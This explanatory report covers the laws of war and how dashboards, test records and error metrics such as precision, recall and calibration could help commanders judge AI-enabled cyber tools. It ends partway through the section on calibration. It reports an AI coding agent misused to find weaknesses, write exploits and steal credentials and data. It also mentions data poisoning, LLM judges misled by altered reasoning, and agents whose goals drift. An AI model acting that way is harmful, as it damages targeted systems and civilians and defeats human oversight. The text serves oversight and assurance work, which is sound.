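# Dashboards and monitoring that help commanders judge whether to rely on AI-enabled cyber tools

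## What the law asks of a commander who uses an AI-enabled cyber tool

An AI-enabled cyber tool is software that uses machine learning to find, choose, attack or defend computer systems, or to advise people who do. When armed forces use one in an armed conflict, they are bound by the treaty and customary rules on the conduct of hostilities, known as the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. Few of these rules mention any particular technology. They apply to people, above all the commander who plans or approves an operation, and whether that commander complied depends largely on what he or she knew, or could have found out, at the time.

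Machine learning makes this hard because neither the commander nor the operator can fully foresee how a learned system will behave on an unfamiliar network, and an adversary may have tampered with the data behind it. The commander must still decide whether to act on its output or let it run. One proposed remedy is to monitor the tool, repeatedly measuring it, its inputs and its effects while it is in service, and to display the results on a dashboard for the person who must decide. In November 2025 a workshop of scholars, some with operational and technical expertise, concluded that commanders are likely to struggle with such judgements until dashboards and more safeguards exist. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at Sciences Po Paris, recorded the discussion in *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) for the Lieber Institute, which studies the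 law of war at West Point, the US military academy.

### What each kind of tool hands to a human

The simplest case is a threat detector, which flags phishing messages or odd network traffic and alerts a human, who decides whether to believe it. A vulnerability finder scans a target for outdated software or faulty settings and lists ways to break in. Neither tool does damage by itself, but damage can result when someone acts on the output, for instance when an alert sets off a coordinated cyber response, another use Klonowska lists.

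*AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy, describes decision-support systems for choosing targets. They rank targets, lay out possible attack paths, simulate courses of action and combine data on how civilian and military systems depend on one another. Predictive models can also help planners assess whether an attack would be proportionate. These systems do not carry out attacks themselves, but they may give the commander an estimate of the harm that the law requires a human to weigh, along with a recommendation. An error in that estimate would also affect the commander's legal judgement.

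A generative model can rewrite malware after a human has approved it, so that it evades defences or exploits whatever weaknesses it finds. The code that runs then differs from the code the human approved. People have even less control over an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. On 13 November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on preselected targets. According to passages Klonowska quotes, the agent found and tested weaknesses, wrote exploit code, harvested passwords, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value, all with minimal supervision.

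A person using a detector can weigh each alert, but a person who launches an agent may exercise judgement only once, at the start, before most of the relevant facts have arisen.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the relevant duties. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) point out in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* that this leaves the legal basis of many rules for American forces unclear. Customary law fills part of this gap. Rule 15 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law sets out the main duties of care and precaution (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Precautions in Attack*).

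The principle of distinction (Articles 48 and 52) limits attacks to combatants and military objectives; civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In cyberspace the target is often a server or a network address with no visible link to its users. Pouw and Pijpers observe that soldiers and civilians may share it, its function can change, and proxies can hide who is behind it. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The US Department of Defense added a discussion of verification to its Law of War Manual in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, explained in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that personnel must presume a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a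 military objective. When the tool proposed the target, the commander's decision depends on how much weight that proposal deserves as information.

Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), the cyber chapter of the American Manual, includes effects on private computers networked to a military target in the potential harm, but generally excludes a minor, brief loss of internet service and the resulting loss of online trade.

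A commander whose attack passes this test must still take feasible precautions, meaning steps to spare civilians that are practicable in the circumstances. Article 57(2) lists several: verifying the target, choosing means and methods that reduce civilian harm, giving warnings, and suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For cyber operations, *Principle of precautions* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online legal reference, suggests assessing how military and civilian networks connect, estimating secondary effects, and identifying networks that serve specially protected objects.

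A precaution can itself endanger the attacker. The first *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 restatement of cyber law by a group of experts, considers an attacker who decides not to map the enemy's network for fear that the mapping would reveal information useful for a counterattack. Most of the experts accepted that this risk could make mapping infeasible, but refused to count it as military advantage in the proportionality calculation. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an operator who switches off a tool's status reports because the traffic might expose the intrusion.

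The broadest duty, in Article 57(1), requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. It is a duty of conduct, and it generally requires more care as the risk to civilians rises. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) described precautions in attack as a continuous obligation that usually runs up to the execution of the attack and sometimes through it. The period during the attack is short for a bomb, but an agent may work inside a network for weeks.

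Under the reasonable commander standard, all these decisions are judged against what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time, without hindsight. Krass stressed that the law allows timely decisions based on good-faith assessments, even in high-intensity conflict. The workshop participants concluded that because faster operations leave fewer feasible precautions, relying on an AI output without further checks may at times be reasonable. Speed also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly weighing other information. Reasonable reliance and automation bias look the same from outside, because in both cases someone approved an output without checking it. They differ in whether that person had the time and means to check it.

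The person responsible for taking precautions may change. Some parties to Protocol I have declared that certain precautions bind only commanders at or above a specific level. The IIHL speaker disagreed, saying the duty falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take precautions. In the United States, according to Bobenrieth and Watts, the publicly known rule is that the president approves offensive cyber operations unless he delegates that authority to the secretary of defence. They expect large-scale war to shift such authority to dispersed units with few specialists. Their example is a 2017 exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school advised a corps operations centre alone for three weeks. She would have got little help from a dashboard that only a data scientist could read.

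### When a cyber operation is an attack

The rules of distinction and proportionality, and the detailed precautions of Article 57(2), apply to attacks. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence ...", so a defensive tool that strikes back may legally be carrying out an attack. An operation can count as violent because of its effects alone. States widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects, and several also count foreseeable indirect harm. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because an operation against the electricity network cut off their hospital's power.

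Legal experts disagree about whether a cyber operation causes damage when it stops a machine from working without breaking it. In Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, which replaced the 2013 edition, most of the expert group held that loss of functionality is damage if restoring it requires replacing physical components. That majority split over whether lesser repairs also count, and a minority held that loss of functionality alone is never damage. Most of the group also held that data are intangible and therefore not an "object", so an operation that destroys only data is not an attack unless physical harm foreseeably follows. Neither NATO nor any state has endorsed the manual, though it has been highly influential.

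Hours before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a Russian operation against the satellite company Viasat used wiper malware to disable modems and routers. Under the Tallinn majority's test, this was an attack if the owners had to replace hardware, but not if a restart would have restored everything. Governments use different tests. Israel requires physical damage. France counts an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily, and the adversary has to act to restore it, for instance by reinstalling a network. NATO left the matter out of a recent joint publication because its members could not agree.

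Sections 16.5.1 and 16.5.2 of the US Department of Defense's Manual, which cover the rules on targeting, do not positively define a cyber attack. They instead give factors that suggest an operation is *not* an attack, namely that its effects are only reversible or only temporary, with examples such as defacing a government webpage or briefly disrupting communications. A US statement of 2016 added other factors, including whether the effects are kinetic, their nature and scope, and their connection to the conflict. Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that the Manual borrows its test from the rules on resort to force, so that a cyber operation is an attack if its effects, brought about by physical means, would count as a use of force. The Manual's text does not support this reading, because the passage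 she quotes is in section 16.3, which deals with the United Nations Charter and covers cases such as triggering a nuclear meltdown or opening a dam above a populated area. In her earlier article with Watts, Bobenrieth found only the negative definition and noted that three reissues of the Manual since 2015 had not changed the chapter in substance.

The Tallinn majority looks at what a repair would take, while American lawyers weigh the nature and permanence of the effects. Both approaches require a forecast of the tool's effects, so knowledge of the tool matters even before the proportionality assessment. If a commander approves malware as a temporary disruption and field reports then indicate that some devices do not recover, the expected effect of the next release is no longer temporary, and its legal category may have changed even though the plan is the same.

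### What remains below the threshold

The American Manual also limits operations that are not attacks. They must not target enemy civilians or civilian objects unless this is militarily necessary, and they should not cause civilians or neutrals needless inconvenience. If they seize or destroy enemy property, the necessities of war must imperatively demand it. Bobenrieth and Watts fairly criticize the chapter for not explaining what seizure or destruction means for data. For example, locking an enemy out of its own system looks much like seizure.

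The law is less clear on whether precautions apply below the threshold of an attack. In section 16.5.3 the Department wrote that parties using "cyber operations" should take precautions to minimise harm to civilian infrastructure and users, and one could read this as covering every cyber operation. Bobenrieth and Watts prefer to read the duty as limited to attacks, partly because the sentence uses "should", whereas a firm obligation would use "must".

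Lawyers disagree along similar lines about the duty of constant care in the first paragraph of Article 57. Some argue that it must apply only to attacks because the rest of the article concerns attacks. The ICRC treats it as an independent obligation covering all manoeuvres and other activities carried out with a view to combat. The United Kingdom likewise expects commanders to bear in mind how anything they plan will affect civilians, and to reduce that effect as far as possible. The American Manual hardly mentions constant care and takes no position on whether it binds the United States as customary law.

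Pouw and Pijpers give an example in which two allies use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and exploits its own targets in near real time and disables several military systems, with severe indirect consequences for civilians. State A classes the operation as an attack and must apply Articles 51, 52 and 57(2). State B classes it as an ordinary military operation and considers itself free of those rules, although both states owe a duty of constant care. Pouw and Pijpers fear that this will tempt states to design operations that stay just below the threshold of an attack. The difference in classification also means that two commanders in the same coalition could have different legal duties in response to identical monitoring results.

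### The two expert meetings of 2025

In September 2025 the Lieber Institute led a panel on AI at the Fourth Annual Symposium on Cyber and International Law. According to Bobenrieth's account for the Lieber Institute, the panelists agreed that commanders must keep a reasonable awareness of what happens within their command, even where AI has taken over part of the work. Commanders must also watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways and determine in real time whether its use is still lawful. One reason was data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, because a poisoned tool may produce unlawful results while appearing to work. The background to the discussion was command responsibility, under which a commander can answer for the crimes of subordinates. The panel's position amounts to a demand for monitoring, but Bobenrieth does not describe how a commander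 would see the signs.

The Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held an online workshop on 12 and 13 November, with Pouw and Pijpers among the organisers. Participants worried that a conscientious commander might look for more information about a tool's weaknesses and not find enough. Such a commander might turn to an engineer posted with the unit, who should have been monitoring model performance, spotting deviations from expected behaviour and warning of possible breaches. This is the closest Klonowska's report comes to specifying a dashboard. She adds that techniques for testing AI are limited and often cannot provide greater certainty, which is presumably why participants asked for safeguards and test protocols as well as displays. Both accounts are short summaries of expert opinion, without votes or case studies, and have no legal force.

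Workshop participants disagreed about how new the problem is. Some held that AI does not change the range of effects a cyber operation can have, so it changes the degree of the difficulty, not its kind, and existing law generally suffices. Others answered that AI is developing too fast for anyone to be confident of this, that its workings and future versions are hard to predict, and that the scale and frequency of operations may soon exceed what states can defend against. They wanted lawyers to keep revisiting their conclusions. The workshop's stated conclusion matched the first view. The September panel agreed, and its members contrasted AI with the arrival of cyber operations, where lawyers had found differences in kind. Pouw and Pijpers add that much of what people blame on AI in cyberspace comes from vague legal terms, the nature of networks, or features of AI that cause the same difficulties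 in a drone.

The "degree" view seems right about the rules, since nobody at either meeting identified one that AI makes inapplicable. But this is less reassuring for the commander, who needs some forecast of harm to judge proportionality. If a tool is too unpredictable, the commander cannot make a meaningful forecast, however sound the legal framework.

### Where monitoring enters a law that does not mention it

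No rule of the law of armed conflict mentions dashboards, and the Cyber Law Toolkit notes that the law prescribes no specific way to discharge the duties of precaution. A dashboard is neither necessary nor sufficient for a commander to comply.

Monitoring matters in law because it changes what a commander knows and what is feasible, and the commander's duties depend on both. When a display shows that a tool has begun to reach machines outside the target network, the expected civilian harm changes, and so does what a reasonable commander would do. A commander with twenty minutes cannot wait two days for an analyst's check, but can read a result that is already on a screen. The Toolkit also records that the standard of feasibility evolves with time and experience. As working monitors become common, a decision not to look at one will be harder to excuse.

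This argument has a limit. The United States has long rejected the idea that a force which owns precision-guided munitions must always use them. The US Department of Defense applies the same reasoning to cyber tools that are expected to cause less incidental damage, since the choice also depends on cost, effectiveness and the risk of revealing a capability. By analogy, owning one well-monitored tool would not oblige a force to use only that tool. But this reasoning concerns the choice of weapon, and it is a much weaker defense for a commander who failed to read the monitoring results for the tool in use despite having them and the time to read them.

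## What the display must tell the commander, and the test record behind it

Deciding whether something is a "military objective" or whether harm would be "excessive" takes judgement, and monitoring software can only count and measure. A dashboard therefore helps a commander by showing the facts relevant to that legal judgement and how strong the evidence for them is.

In a hypothetical operation, a force has gained access to a network of 2,000 computers in an adversary's port city. The adversary's navy uses some of them to organise supplies, while others belong to the port authority, shipping firms and a hospital. An AI-enabled tool examines the software, traffic and user accounts on each machine and labels it military or civilian. It labels 300 military, and the force plans to send them a command that burns out their power circuits. Because this destroys hardware, it is an attack even under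 the strictest test that governments use, so the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply. Testers had earlier run the tool on other networks where they knew who used each machine. They checked 200 of its military labels and found eight wrong.

### From legal question to signal

| Legal question | Fact the commander needs | Measurable signal | What the signal cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
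| Distinction: is each machine a military objective? | How often the tool labels a civilian machine military on a network like this one | Share of military labels that testers found wrong; share of today's machines that resemble those in the tests | Whether one particular machine is military; whether its use has changed since the tool examined it |
| Proportionality: would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | What else would stop working | Number of civilian services that depend on the 300 machines; earlier forecasts of harm compared with results | Dependencies that nobody has mapped; the value of the military advantage; whether the harm is excessive |
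| Precautions: what further feasible step would spare civilians? | How many errors another check would catch, and how long it would take | Errors before and after human review; review time; result of the last stop drill | Whether this operation can afford the delay |
| Choice between available means: would another method cause less civilian harm? | How the tool compares with human analysts, or burning out circuits with a reversible effect | Errors and time for each method on the same test machines; recovery times in trials | How an untested alternative would perform here; what it would cost to reveal a capability |

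The tool infers military use from other features because it cannot observe it directly. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains this with the example of uniforms. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is only evidence that he does. Several weak indicators can together be strong evidence, but they will sometimes point to a civilian. Wolf argues that a first precaution is to establish how often this happens, because the answer helps determine whether the method is lawful and whether improving it is worthwhile. He writes about systems that select people and physical objects, but the same reasoning applies to computers. His "rate of false positives" sometimes means the share of flagged targets that are civilian, which can differ greatly from the share of civilians that the system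 flags.

Operators also choose how strong the evidence must be before the tool applies a military label. In one of Wolf's examples, a system that accepts only a complete match is wrong about one flag in 100 but misses half of the real targets. If it accepts a 90 percent match, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians. The display should show the threshold in use, since an error rate measured at one threshold may not hold at another.

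Knowing the error rate also helps a commander decide which precautions are feasible. Wolf weighs the humanitarian benefit of a precaution against its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower check would halve the errors among the 300 military labels. If two labels in ten are wrong, the check spares 30 civilian machines, but if one in 100 is wrong, it spares one or two. A delay of several hours is easier to justify for 30 machines than for two, though it may also be justified if one of the two runs the hospital's ventilators. Wolf doubts that a human reviewer could retrace a complex classification in the time available. The reviewer could still judge whether the result looks plausible, or check information the tool did not consider, such as the hospital's published network addresses.

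Network addresses can pass from one computer to another, so an attack can hit the wrong machine even if the tool labelled the target correctly. During the Kosovo war, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building, and Wolf concludes that the duty to verify covers this kind of error too. The display should therefore show when the tool last confirmed that each address still leads to the machine it labelled.

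Proportionality is the hardest of the four to support with measurements. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. Related behaviour can still be measured. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) turns rules from Protocol I into metrics for language models' targeting decisions, and bases its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm on an American military concept, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. But a threshold fixed in advance cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate, because that depends on the advantage expected from the particular attack.

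Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why an AI-supported method should produce more false positives than a human one. A force choosing between them has to test both on the same cases to find out which produces more.

### Why every signal needs a baseline

Suppose the tool labels 15 percent of the port's machines as military. This number means little without a baseline, the record of how the tool behaved in testing. If the tool labelled between 10 and 20 percent on similar networks, today's result is ordinary. If it never went above 5 percent, either the port is unusual or the tool no longer works as it did. The tool's stated confidence and the number of errors that reviewers catch need baselines too.

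The baseline must be a range, because some results vary even when nothing has gone wrong. It must also come from comparable networks, or an ordinary port's network will look abnormal compared with those of office buildings. A result that matches the baseline may still be wrong. For example, the tool could label 15 percent of machines military in both the baseline networks and the port, but pick the wrong machines in the port. Only ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the tool, would reveal this error, and during an operation it often arrives late or never.

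### The tested envelope and the assurance case

A baseline is informative only within the tested envelope, the range of tasks, networks and conditions for which test evidence exists. The port tool's envelope would include the operating systems and languages tested, the mix of military and civilian machines, the threshold, and whether anyone had tried to disguise the military machines. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a military environment. Every envelope therefore has gaps, and the commander needs to know when the current task falls into one.

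A change of task can take a tool outside its envelope even if the software stays the same. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, an American system that operators first used to analyse video and later repurposed for targeting. Testers may have assessed the port tool as an aid to analysts who would examine each machine before anyone acted. A force that used the tool's labels directly to choose what to destroy would then have no test evidence for that use.

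The force needs an assurance case to get from test results to a decision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a claim about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why evidence from tests supports a claim about the system in service. For the port tool, the claim might be that fewer than one in ten of its military labels in the port are wrong. The evidence is the eight errors in 200 labels. The argument is that the port resembles the test networks and that the model and threshold are unchanged.

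If the adversary has renamed its naval computers to look like a shipping firm's, and vice versa, the test results are still correct but the claim may be false. Richard and colleagues worry most about this kind of failure. A programme with clear claims and plenty of test data can appear well assured even though nobody has examined the argument that connects the data to the claims.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

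In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues set out to determine how much confidence current methods can justify in such systems, and what to do about the remaining uncertainty.

The researchers screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. A practice counted if the document described a distinct activity in enough detail to show what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test, keeping only the eight assumptions that the descriptions stated or directly implied. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists.

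Three of the assumptions are that testers can divide a system's behaviour into classes and sample from each, that they know in advance which inputs it will receive, and that they know which tools and databases it will connect to. But an agent devises its own actions, chooses its own sources and may acquire new tools after certification. In one of the study's hypothetical scenarios, an agent proposes to reassign two units, one that does maintenance and one that is about to screen the main force during its most vulnerable period. A test plan that puts both proposals in the class "unit reassignment" might sample only the harmless one.

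Another three concern stability. Testers treat repeated trials as independent draws from a stable process, expect evidence to remain valid until someone declares a change to the system, and judge behaviour against a fixed objective. In an agent, each step feeds the next, so small variations can build up into very different results. The agent's objective may also shift, either because new intelligence has arrived or because the agent has misread the commander's intent, and its output may look the same in both cases.

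The seventh assumption is that tests of a system's parts predict how the whole system will behave. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. The eighth assumption is that a human operator understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to stop unacceptable behaviour.

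According to Richard and colleagues, agents weaken all eight. The tests may be sound and the results accurate, but the results are no longer a reliable basis for predicting behaviour in service.

### When memory changes and the version number does not

For a dashboard, the most troublesome of these assumptions is that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, because a software version is easy to display. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group. When the watch changes, it gives the relieving officer a mix of actual observations and its own earlier inferences. The agent's memories influence what it does next, but they did not exist when testers examined it. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested system but remove the continuity that the navy wanted. Because the software is the same, current practice does not call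 for a new test, and the records still describe an unchanged system.

The scenario is invented, but Dabas and colleagues (2026), whom the study cites, compared agents with a memory-free control and found that accumulated memory can change behaviour. An agentic version of the port tool could guess on Monday that a server belongs to the navy, store the guess as a fact, and on Thursday label 20 machines military because they exchange traffic with that server. A display that reported only the software version would not show that the tool's behaviour had changed.

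Richard and colleagues discuss one remedy, keeping a frozen twin, which is a copy of the system exactly as certified, including its starting memory. Staff periodically run a sample of live inputs through the twin and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service. A growing difference would suggest that the agent's memory has moved its behaviour away from the baseline, though it would not show which of the two is right.

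### Claims that testers may still be able to support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They derive ten narrower claims and think evidence could support several of them if the methods mature.

The first limits trust to a particular role and context. Carmakers define the roads, weather and speeds for which they design an automated vehicle, and testers sample scenarios within those limits. Armed forces could do the same for a mission, but an adversary will try to create conditions that nobody listed. For the port tool, a defensible claim would cover labelling office computers on networks of a stated type, but not cyber targeting in general.

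Testers may also be able to recognise an unsafe course of action even when the final answer looks acceptable, but they must assess the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps, including tool calls and intermediate results. Using another language model as the judge saves labour but is risky. Richard and colleagues report research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They regard such judges as better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

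Firm rules can govern some high-consequence actions. A checker between the agent and its tools can block a forbidden action, such as sending the destructive command to an address on a protected list. This works for rules that programmers can state exactly, but not for one like "Spare civilians where feasible."

Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs by repeating a task many times with the same model, settings, tools and initial memory. The spread of results sets the baseline's range, so that staff can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. An agent can be severely unstable on individual tasks even when its average results are good.

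The other six claims are about tracing a change in behaviour to its cause, correcting it in time, and understanding groups of agents that work together. Many of the methods for supporting the ten claims appear only in preprints.

### Evidence with an expiry condition

Some evidence can be gathered only once an agent is in service, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding it as a continuing decision. Where evidence is missing, they propose defining the conditions under which existing evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

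A calendar date would be the simplest condition, but it is a weak one for software because a test record could be out of date the day it is signed. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, point out that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the AI models on them may have to change within days or hours. Richard and colleagues therefore also consider conditions tied to events. A measured change in behaviour could reopen approval, a practice they model on aviation and nuclear power. For declared updates, screening rules could determine which test results remain valid, and a plan agreed in advance could allow a limited range of changes. If a new agent joins a group, the whole group would need a fresh assessment.

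Legal reviewers face a similar problem. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of evolving cyber weapons to consider when a tool that learns needs a new review.

Nobody has yet established how large a change in behaviour should trigger revalidation, rollback or withdrawal, and Richard and colleagues name this as a primary unresolved question. Until then, an expiry condition is partly a guess. It is still better than an undated test result, because someone must decide in advance what would make the result unreliable.

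### How far the study applies to cyber tools

Richard and colleagues study command and control, not cyber operations, and they exclude classical machine learning. If the port tool only labels each machine from a fixed set of features, their findings do not apply to it directly, though they would apply by analogy to a version that explores the network, selects its own queries and stores its conclusions.

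The study also relies on public documents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and formal documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal relationships. More importantly, they inferred that agents strain the eight assumptions from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no experiments to confirm it. The mechanisms are plausible, and cited studies support several of them, but the study does not show how often a test record fails in military service.

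They did not assess whether human supervision works. This is one of the eight assumptions, but testing it requires experiments with human operators, which their documents did not cover. They add that a system's performance must be measured before anyone can judge whether an operator relies on it to the right degree. A commander with an excellent test record may therefore still lack evidence that the staff watching the tool would notice a failure and stop it.

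### A sketch of the display

For the port operation, the commander's screen might have six lines.

| Line | Specimen reading | What the commander can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Current task against tested envelope | 240 of the 300 machines inside; 60 run crane-control software absent from the tests | The measured error rate has no support for the 60 |
| Measured error, with uncertainty | 8 of 200 military labels wrong (4 percent; 95 percent interval about 2 to 8 percent) | Some of the 300 are probably civilian |
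| Age of the evidence | Tests finished 41 days ago; expires at 60 days or on any model update | Still valid under the force's own rule |
| Open alerts | One: unfamiliar software has become more common since yesterday | The network may be moving away from test conditions |
| Integrity of model and data | Model file matches the tested copy; one of three data feeds unverified | Someone may have tampered with part of the input |
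| Ability to stop | Staff can cancel until they send the command; last drill three hours ago | The last chance to prevent an error comes before release |

The interval on the second line reflects only the limited number of labels testers checked. It does not account for any difference between the port and the test networks, so the first line has to appear next to it. Averaging all six lines into one score would hide the 60 untested machines. A commander who sees the lines separately could order an analyst to examine those machines, or could leave them out of the attack.

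A matching model file on the integrity line shows that nobody has altered the model since testing, but if someone poisoned the training data earlier, the tested copy has the same flaw. According to the Lieber Institute, participants in the November 2025 workshop warned that sabotage of an AI system could go unnoticed for long periods. The display should therefore record where the training data came from and who checked them, as well as whether the file has changed.

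The last line depends on the tool. In the port, staff control when the tool is released, but they cannot undo the damage to a burnt-out circuit. If an agent continues to select and disable machines after launch, a stop button could still limit the damage, as long as the signal reaches the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may operate without communications and act faster than a commander can intervene. For such a tool, the display should show the time since the last contact and how many machines the tool could disable before a stop order took effect.

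## Measuring performance when the truth is late or missing

Testers found that eight of the port tool's 200 military labels were wrong, and the tool has now labelled 300 machines in the port as military. The commander needs to know how many of those 300 are civilian. The error rate from the test applies to them only under certain conditions, and staff may have no chance to check the labels before the attack.

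### Four ways to count errors

When testers know who uses each machine, they can sort the tool's labels into four groups. A military machine is a true positive (TP) if the tool labels it military and a false negative (FN) if the tool labels it civilian. A civilian machine is a false positive (FP) if the tool labels it military and a true negative (TN) if the tool labels it civilian.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning for the port tool |
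|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of military labels that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of military machines that the tool finds |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of civilian machines that the tool labels military |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all machines | Share of all labels that are right |

Precision, the share of machines on the target list that are correctly labeled, bears most directly on harm to civilians because the rest of the list is civilian. If 8 of 200 machines on the list are civilian, precision is 96 percent. Multiplying the false-positive rate by the number of civilian machines on the network gives the number the force would attack by mistake. In both measures, a hospital server and an office printer each count as one error, so the commander still needs to know what the machines do.

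Low recall mainly reduces the military advantage, since any naval computer the tool misses keeps running. In a defensive tool, low recall can also harm civilians, for example by letting an intruder reach a power station's controls unnoticed.

### The same tool on a different network

Suppose the tool finds 95 percent of military machines and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones as military. On a test network of 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian machines, it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 20, so its precision is 950/970, or about 98 percent. On another network of 100 military and 1,900 civilian machines, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 38, so its precision is 95/133, or about 71 percent. About 29 percent of the machines on its target list are now civilian, even though its error rates are the same.

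*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the general relation, which in the port's terms is:

precision = recall / (recall + false-positive rate × civilian machines per military machine)

With 19 civilian machines for each military one, the share of flagged machines that are military is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02 × 19), again about 71 percent. A commander who hears only that the tool has "a 2 percent false-positive rate" could easily think that 2 percent of the targets are civilian.

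Accuracy is even more misleading. It rises from 96.5 percent on the first network to almost 98 percent on the second, because most machines on the second are civilian and the tool recognises those well. A useless tool that labelled every machine civilian would score 95 percent. A display that showed only accuracy would therefore show an improvement when the target list had got worse.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve because real intrusions are rare. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the example of a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms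 for every 99 attacks it catches. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures at least in part.

One remedy is to test on a realistic mix of cases. *DRMD* (2025), a study of malware detection, requires the test set to have the same share of malware as the real world. But a force may not know the mix on an enemy network in advance, so it is safer to record recall and the false-positive rate separately and recalculate precision for several plausible mixes.

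This works only if those two rates carry over to the new network, and they may not. Arp and colleagues trained the detector Drebin on 10,000 harmless Android apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malicious apps came from Chinese stores, the detector's recall was 96 percent. When they also came from Google Play, recall fell to 85 percent, while accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent. A Google Play web address was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, which suggests that the detector had partly learned where apps came from. If all the naval machines in the port tool's tests had used one language and all the civilian ones another, the tool could have learned to tell them apart by language.

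### What a sample of checks can establish

Analysts can measure how the tool performs in the port most directly by checking some of its labels. Suppose they pick 50 of the 300 at random and find four wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 19 percent. (If analysts repeated the exercise many times, at least 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) Across the whole list, that is about six to 57 civilian machines. Checking 200 labels and finding 16 wrong would give the same estimate but narrow the interval to about 5 to 13 percent.

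A check of 60 labels that finds no errors can still miss an error rate near 5 percent. If 5 percent of labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or nearly 5 percent. About a dozen civilian machines could therefore remain among the other 240.

These calculations assume that analysts choose the machines at random. Under time pressure, they may choose machines that are easy to identify, which are probably also the ones the tool gets right.

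Checking flagged machines also does not measure recall, so analysts have to sample the 1,700 machines that the tool labelled civilian. If it missed 14 military machines among them, a random sample of 100 would contain none of the 14 about two times in five. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) describes how customers and vendors make a detector stricter about raising alarms because they can see false alarms but cannot measure what it misses. As a result, more attacks may get through.

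### Whether to believe a stated confidence

Many tools attach a confidence score to each output. The score is useful if the tool is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated tool assigns labels with 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten of them will be correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Testers group outputs by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

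ECE = Σ (share of outputs in group) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

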